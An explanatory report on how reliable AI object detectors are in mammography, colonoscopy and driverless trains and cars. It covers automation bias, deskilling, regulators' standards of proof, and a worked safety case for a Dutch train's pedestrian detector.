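The researchers conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing the AI's misses because readers can dismiss its false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But they warn against adding marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Changing the threshold cannot reduce misses without adding marks, so developers would need a better detector.

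Experienced readers may be good at dismissing false marks in other kinds of scan too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged brain-vessel scans that an AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Readers can check a false mark by looking at it, but they have no such prompt to check for a cancer the AI left unmarked.

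Other results are more favourable. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a higher average AUC with AI assistance on 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. MASAI also partly eases the concern about automation bias. Its radiologists saw the AI's scores during routine screening, and any cancers they missed because they trusted the AI too much did not raise the interval-cancer rate above the non-inferiority margin.

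### Do people lose their skill?

People who work with a detector may also get worse at working without it, which would be dangerous if the detector broke down. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues, whose results Sánchez summarises, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). However, the researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Scimex reports that the researchers stress the limits of an observational study.

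*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
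| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

*Results from Pedersen and colleagues.*

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

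The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Experienced doctors who got no measurable benefit from the AI may have had little reason to depend on it.

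### Do badly placed boxes matter?

A detector can also find an object but put its box in the wrong place. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, 2023), a study at Delft University of Technology, tested whether this affects the people who use the boxes. De Witte created the detections by altering correct boxes. Online workers, about 36 in each of seven conditions, counted the animals in 30 aquarium photographs. De Witte then asked them how much they trusted the system.

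| What people saw | Average counting error | Average time per image | Trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 3.7 | 18.6 s | – |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |
| As many false boxes as real ones | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
| Dots at the centres of the animals | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 57.7 |
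| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 s | 63.7 |

*Results from de Witte.*

Shifting the boxes did not significantly change people's accuracy or trust, but people took almost 13 seconds longer per image. Missing and false boxes reduced accuracy and trust, although people still counted better with them than with no boxes. De Witte therefore recommends that when people will use the output, developers prioritise finding the right objects over placing boxes precisely. Centre dots worked better than correct boxes, perhaps because overlapping boxes are hard to count.

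However, misplaced boxes affect counting less than they affect most tasks that depend on location. De Witte acknowledges that participants may simply have counted the boxes, and shifting a box doesn't change the total. Location matters much more when a doctor takes a tissue sample, and an extra 13 seconds would be too long for a train driver.

Misses may also affect trust differently in safety-critical images. Participants could easily see that half of the fish had no box, so they had good reason to trust the system less. A cancer that an AI misses is often hard for the radiologist to see as well, so she may keep trusting the AI.

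## What do safety regulators accept as proof?

Regulators usually have to decide whether a detector is safe enough before anyone has years of experience with it. European rail law allows a company to compare a new system with one already in use, and some researchers argue that a train driver can count as the existing system. Road rules refer to a hypothetical competent and careful driver. The US medical regulator usually asks whether radiologists do better with the software than without it, while European aviation rules set failure limits that don't depend on human performance.

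### Three routes to approval on European railways

A company that wants to run trains without drivers on European main lines has to show that the risks are acceptable under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). It can do this in three ways:

- It can follow a recognised code of practice that controls the hazard.
- It can compare the new system with a reference system, meaning one that has proved acceptably safe in use.
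- It can estimate the risk explicitly. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident that kills someone but typically affects very few people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown at most one such failure in 10 million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). For accidents with many deaths, the limit is 10⁻⁹.

An independent assessor checks the work but may not dictate which route is used. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) reports that no standards for obstacle detection could serve as a code of practice, which left the second and third routes.

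A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today. It must also have functions and interfaces similar to the new system's, and work under similar operating conditions and in a similar environment.

### Can a train driver be the reference system?

Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can meet these conditions if developers compare each function separately. They report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera and the human eye are similar enough as inputs. The developer of a system with other sensors would have to show at least the same level of safety by another method or with another reference system.

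The regulation's wording seems to allow a reference system to include a driver. Its definition of a "technical system" excludes human operators, but a reference system only has to be a "system", a term that covers any part of the railway that undergoes a technical, operational or organisational change. A company's description of its system must also include the human elements where they are relevant.

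It is harder to say what drivers have proved in use. Railways with drivers have an accepted safety record, but this is partly because they have fences, signals and level-crossing barriers, and because people are rarely on the track. By the accident estimate discussed earlier, drivers avoid only about 12% of collisions. A detector that matches them would leave the risk roughly unchanged on the same line, but not necessarily on one where people often cross the tracks, which would also fail the condition about similar operations.

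Drivers also do much more than detect obstacles. According to Tagiew, a driver may see and brake for buckled rails, damaged overhead wires, faulty crossing gates and loads slipping off passing trains. Drivers can also hear or feel a collision. If a driverless train hits someone without detecting the impact, it may keep going and nobody will call an ambulance. The company has to assign each of these functions to another system or person.

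### A distance instead of a miss rate

Tagiew argues that a simple miss rate does not suit trains, because early detection can help even when the train cannot stop. He gives the example of a car stranded on the track ahead of a train travelling at 130 km/h. The train brakes at 1 m/s² and sounds its horn, which people in the car can hear from up to 350 metres away.

| Car detected at | Speed at impact | Warning time for people in the car |
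|---|---|---|
| 652 m | No collision | – |
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14 s |
| 350 m | 88 km/h | 12 s |
| 240 m | 103 km/h | 7 s |
| 60 m | 124 km/h | 2 s |

*Calculated from Tagiew's assumptions.*

His proposed metric therefore measures both the distance by which the system has detected X% of obstacles and the number of false alarms per hour. Changing the threshold moves the system along a trade-off curve between the two. An obstacle that the system never detects counts the same as one it detects on contact.

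The distance means little unless X is high. If X is 50, a detector that finds half the people at 700 metres and never finds the rest would score 700 metres. Field experiments with drivers also report mostly medians, so they don't include a human figure for X = 99, where the dangerous late detections would show up.

For false alarms, Tagiew cites an earlier German project that suggested a limit of one unnecessary emergency stop per 10,000 hours. If the camera takes ten images a second, that is one unnecessary stop per 360 million images. He proposes a looser limit for the horn, one false alarm per 100 hours, because sounding it unnecessarily does not delay other trains.

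### What 49 driverless runs can show

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for the EU research programme Europe's Rail. Between June and September 2025, a Dutch train with a safety driver but no passengers on board made 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede, covering about 392 kilometres in total in under ten hours of running. All the runs were in daylight, and most were in dry weather.

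The trial is good evidence that the parts of such a system can work together on a real railway. The train followed its timetable, coupled to other trains and braked when its perception computer failed. In early tests, the safety drivers had to intervene as the train approached obstacles, but not after the developers fixed the problems.

The evidence about detecting people is much weaker. The team placed an adult-sized mannequin in a reflective vest on a track in the yard and drove towards it at 20 km/h. They made at least ten runs and reported no misses. Ten independent successes would support a sensitivity of at least 74% with 95% confidence, but these runs were not independent because they used similar mannequins in similar conditions. The 392 kilometres add little evidence because almost nobody was standing on the track.

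The train's stereo camera consistently detected people up to 50 metres away while the train stood still in another yard. A second set of sensors reached 70 metres but was not active in the moving tests. The train can stop within 20 metres from 20 km/h, so a 50-metre detection range is enough at that speed. The team calculated that it needs 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h. If it detected someone 50 metres away at that speed, it would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached them.

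Drivers in the German field experiments noticed a person in a safety jacket from a median of 400 metres. The camera's 50 metres is the distance at which it detected consistently, a stricter measure than a median, but this difference is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. No driver took a matching test, so the trial does not show how far the detector falls short of people.

The trial was also far too short to measure the rate of false alarms. Even if the train had made no unnecessary emergency stops in 9 hours and 45 minutes, that would only support a rate below about one every three hours. Showing that it meets the limit of one per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a false stop. The train did slow down for people standing safely behind the line on the platform.

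Braakman and colleagues say their system is not ready for operational use. They tested it only under favourable conditions and deliberately left out emergencies, infrastructure faults, night and severe weather.

### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Where the regulation gives no specific rule for avoiding a collision, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the text reproduced by Lexploria. An annex describes two driver models that testers can use to decide which collisions such a driver could prevent.

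The simpler model represents the driver's response as a sequence of delays. When another car cuts in, the model driver perceives a risk once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Over the next 0.6 seconds, braking increases to 0.774 times gravitational acceleration. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels 19 metres before it starts to brake and about 42 metres before it stops.

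This driver always notices the other car and always takes the same time to react, whereas real drivers sometimes react very late or not at all. The model can therefore show how quickly a car should brake after detecting a danger, but not what rate of misses is acceptable.

The model may also represent a careful driver poorly. When researchers ran both models through 38 near-crashes recorded in the United States, the simpler one generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in some cases where the drivers had not. However, the near-crashes include only drivers who reacted in time, so the comparison overstates how well people avoid crashes.

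Britain has put a similar standard into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to frame its principles so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes this standard as higher than that of the average driver, who may be distracted or drunk. Under the draft, any data developers use on human drivers should come from sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in comparable places.

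The department decided against a numerical target such as a fixed reduction in collisions. It expects early British fleets to be too small to show whether they meet such a target, and officials would have collision statistics only after authorising a vehicle. The ten draft principles instead describe how vehicles should behave, for example that they should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". Officials are also adapting the framework for assessing driving examiners to automated vehicles.

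A driving test works for people partly because an examiner can expect someone who notices one pedestrian to notice the next in similar circumstances. That assumption is less safe for a neural network, which may find one pedestrian and miss another because his legs are together. An examiner might watch a car for hours without seeing the situation in which its detector fails, so the detector itself also needs large-scale testing.

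Another draft principle is that automated vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. To check this for a detector, testers would need separate miss rates for groups such as children and wheelchair users, since an overall average could hide a large difference between groups.

The newest international rule leaves even more to the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposal behind the rule, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework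 For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer's safety management needs an audit, that monitoring must continue in service, and that the system may not rely on learning that changes it as it drives.

The new rule keeps the competent and careful driver, but as a "general concept". Under wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define and apply this concept, and no method would be presumed better than another. This allows new kinds of evidence, but two manufacturers could compare their vehicles with very different drivers and both claim to meet the standard.

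### Why crash figures do not measure a detector

The Department for Transport cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These results are encouraging for the vehicles as a whole, but they come from one company in American cities.

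Crash statistics don't measure how often the vehicles' detectors miss pedestrians. A car may avoid someone its camera missed because another sensor detected them, because it was driving slowly, or because the person stepped back.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the camera's detector | 1,000 | 250 |
| Of these, found by another sensor | 950 | 0 |
| Of the rest, people who step back in time | 25 | 125 |
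| Collisions caused by misses | 25 | 125 |

*Invented example.*

Fleet A's detector misses four times as many people, but the fleet has a fifth as many of these collisions. If a developer put that detector in a vehicle without the second sensor, the good crash record would no longer apply. Crash figures also combine many software versions, so regulators cannot tell from them whether the latest version is worse at finding pedestrians.

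Even 56.7 million miles is a small sample for measuring death rates. American roads have somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause, on average, less than one death over 56.7 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about an even chance of causing none.

### Aviation and medicine

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) assesses a learned component against a permitted failure rate rather than a pilot's performance. In large aircraft, this rate depends on what a failure could cause, with a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. Engineers divide this limit among the parts of the system, including any neural network.

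In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. They have to keep the training and test data separate, estimate how well the network will perform on new data, and test whether small changes to the input disrupt its output. They must also check the finished version on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers only networks that stop learning before approval. It does not yet cover the most autonomous uses, so it mainly concerns systems that assist or work with people.

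Very low failure rates are still hard to prove by testing. Showing that a runway detector meets a failure limit of 10⁻⁵ per landing would need about 300,000 independent landings without a failure, so developers have to rely partly on other instruments or a pilot to catch its errors.

For software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires a reader study showing that radiologists perform better with the software than without it. Developers also test the software alone. They fix the test plan in advance and include enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance in each.

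A detector can pass such a study even if it finds fewer tumours than the radiologists do, as long as it finds some that they miss, so approval on this basis is not evidence that the software could replace them. The study of prostate scans with 61 readers has the right design for testing whether AI helps readers, because the same people read the same scans with and without it.

The FDA also lets developers include a plan for later changes in the original application. If the agency accepts the plan, they can retrain the software within the agreed limits without a new application. This makes improvements faster, but patients depend on the tests in the plan to catch a version that performs worse.

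### A safety case for one detector

As an example of a safety case, suppose the operator of the Dutch train wants to run it without a driver in a yard, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather. The main claim of the safety case is that the train will not hit an adult on the track.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from the trial | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The train can stop in time | It needs 20 m to stop and aims to stay 15 m away, which is less than the 50 m detection range | The rails may be slippery |
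| The detector finds people on the track | No misses in at least ten runs | Ten runs are too few |
| The tests cover the people in the yard | An adult-sized mannequin in a reflective vest | Someone may be crouching or wearing dark clothes |
| A fault makes the train stop | It braked when the perception computer failed | A miss is not a fault, so the train continues |

*Constructed from the results of Braakman and colleagues.*

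The first step is the strongest, but only at this speed. Braakman and colleagues estimate that their system could handle speeds up to 34 km/h, at which the train needs the full 50 metres to stop and would stop right at the person. With the 15-metre gap, the limit falls to about 28 km/h.

The amount of testing for the second step depends on the legal route, which the regulation lets the company choose. If someone is on the track ahead of the train once every 1,000 operating hours, the detector may miss at most one such person in 10,000 to stay within 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. If the operator instead uses drivers as the reference system and they miss one person in 100, about 300 such encounters are enough.

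The number of encounters needed multiplies with the conditions the data must cover. A vest or dark clothes, three postures, dry or wet weather, bright or dim light, and straight or curved track alone make 48 combinations, and 300 encounters in each would total 14,400. An operator can reduce this number by restricting where and when the train runs, or by arguing from physics that some combinations are no harder than others, though the safety case could fail if any such argument is wrong.

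A mathematical shortcut can also break the case. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, consider a pedestrian detector with an average precision of 90.2%. They suggest accepting a detection if it appears in at least two of three frames, and calculate that this raises the score to 97.3%:

3 × 0.902² × 0.098 + 0.902³ = 0.973

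This treats average precision as the chance of detecting a pedestrian in a frame, which it is not. It also assumes the three frames are independent. The detector could easily miss the same person in all three, in which case voting across the frames would not help.

Once the train is in service, the operator has to watch for signs that the safety argument no longer holds. Unnecessary stops are easy to count, but if the system misses a person who then steps aside, there may be no record of the miss. The Dutch train carries a laser scanner that its braking system did not use in the moving tests. Running the scanner in the background and reviewing every case where it disagrees with the camera would reveal some of the camera's misses, but not those the scanner also missed.

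The operator may also want to retrain the detector after finding such misses. Under the European Commission's rail regulation, the company making a change decides whether the change is significant for safety, unless a national rule settles the matter. If the company decides that it isn't significant, it has to document its reasons but doesn't have to repeat the full risk assessment. A company could describe retraining as a minor software update, even though the new network may miss people that the old one found. The safety case should therefore state in advance which tests every new version has to pass, including a test that it still detects everyone whom earlier versions detected.
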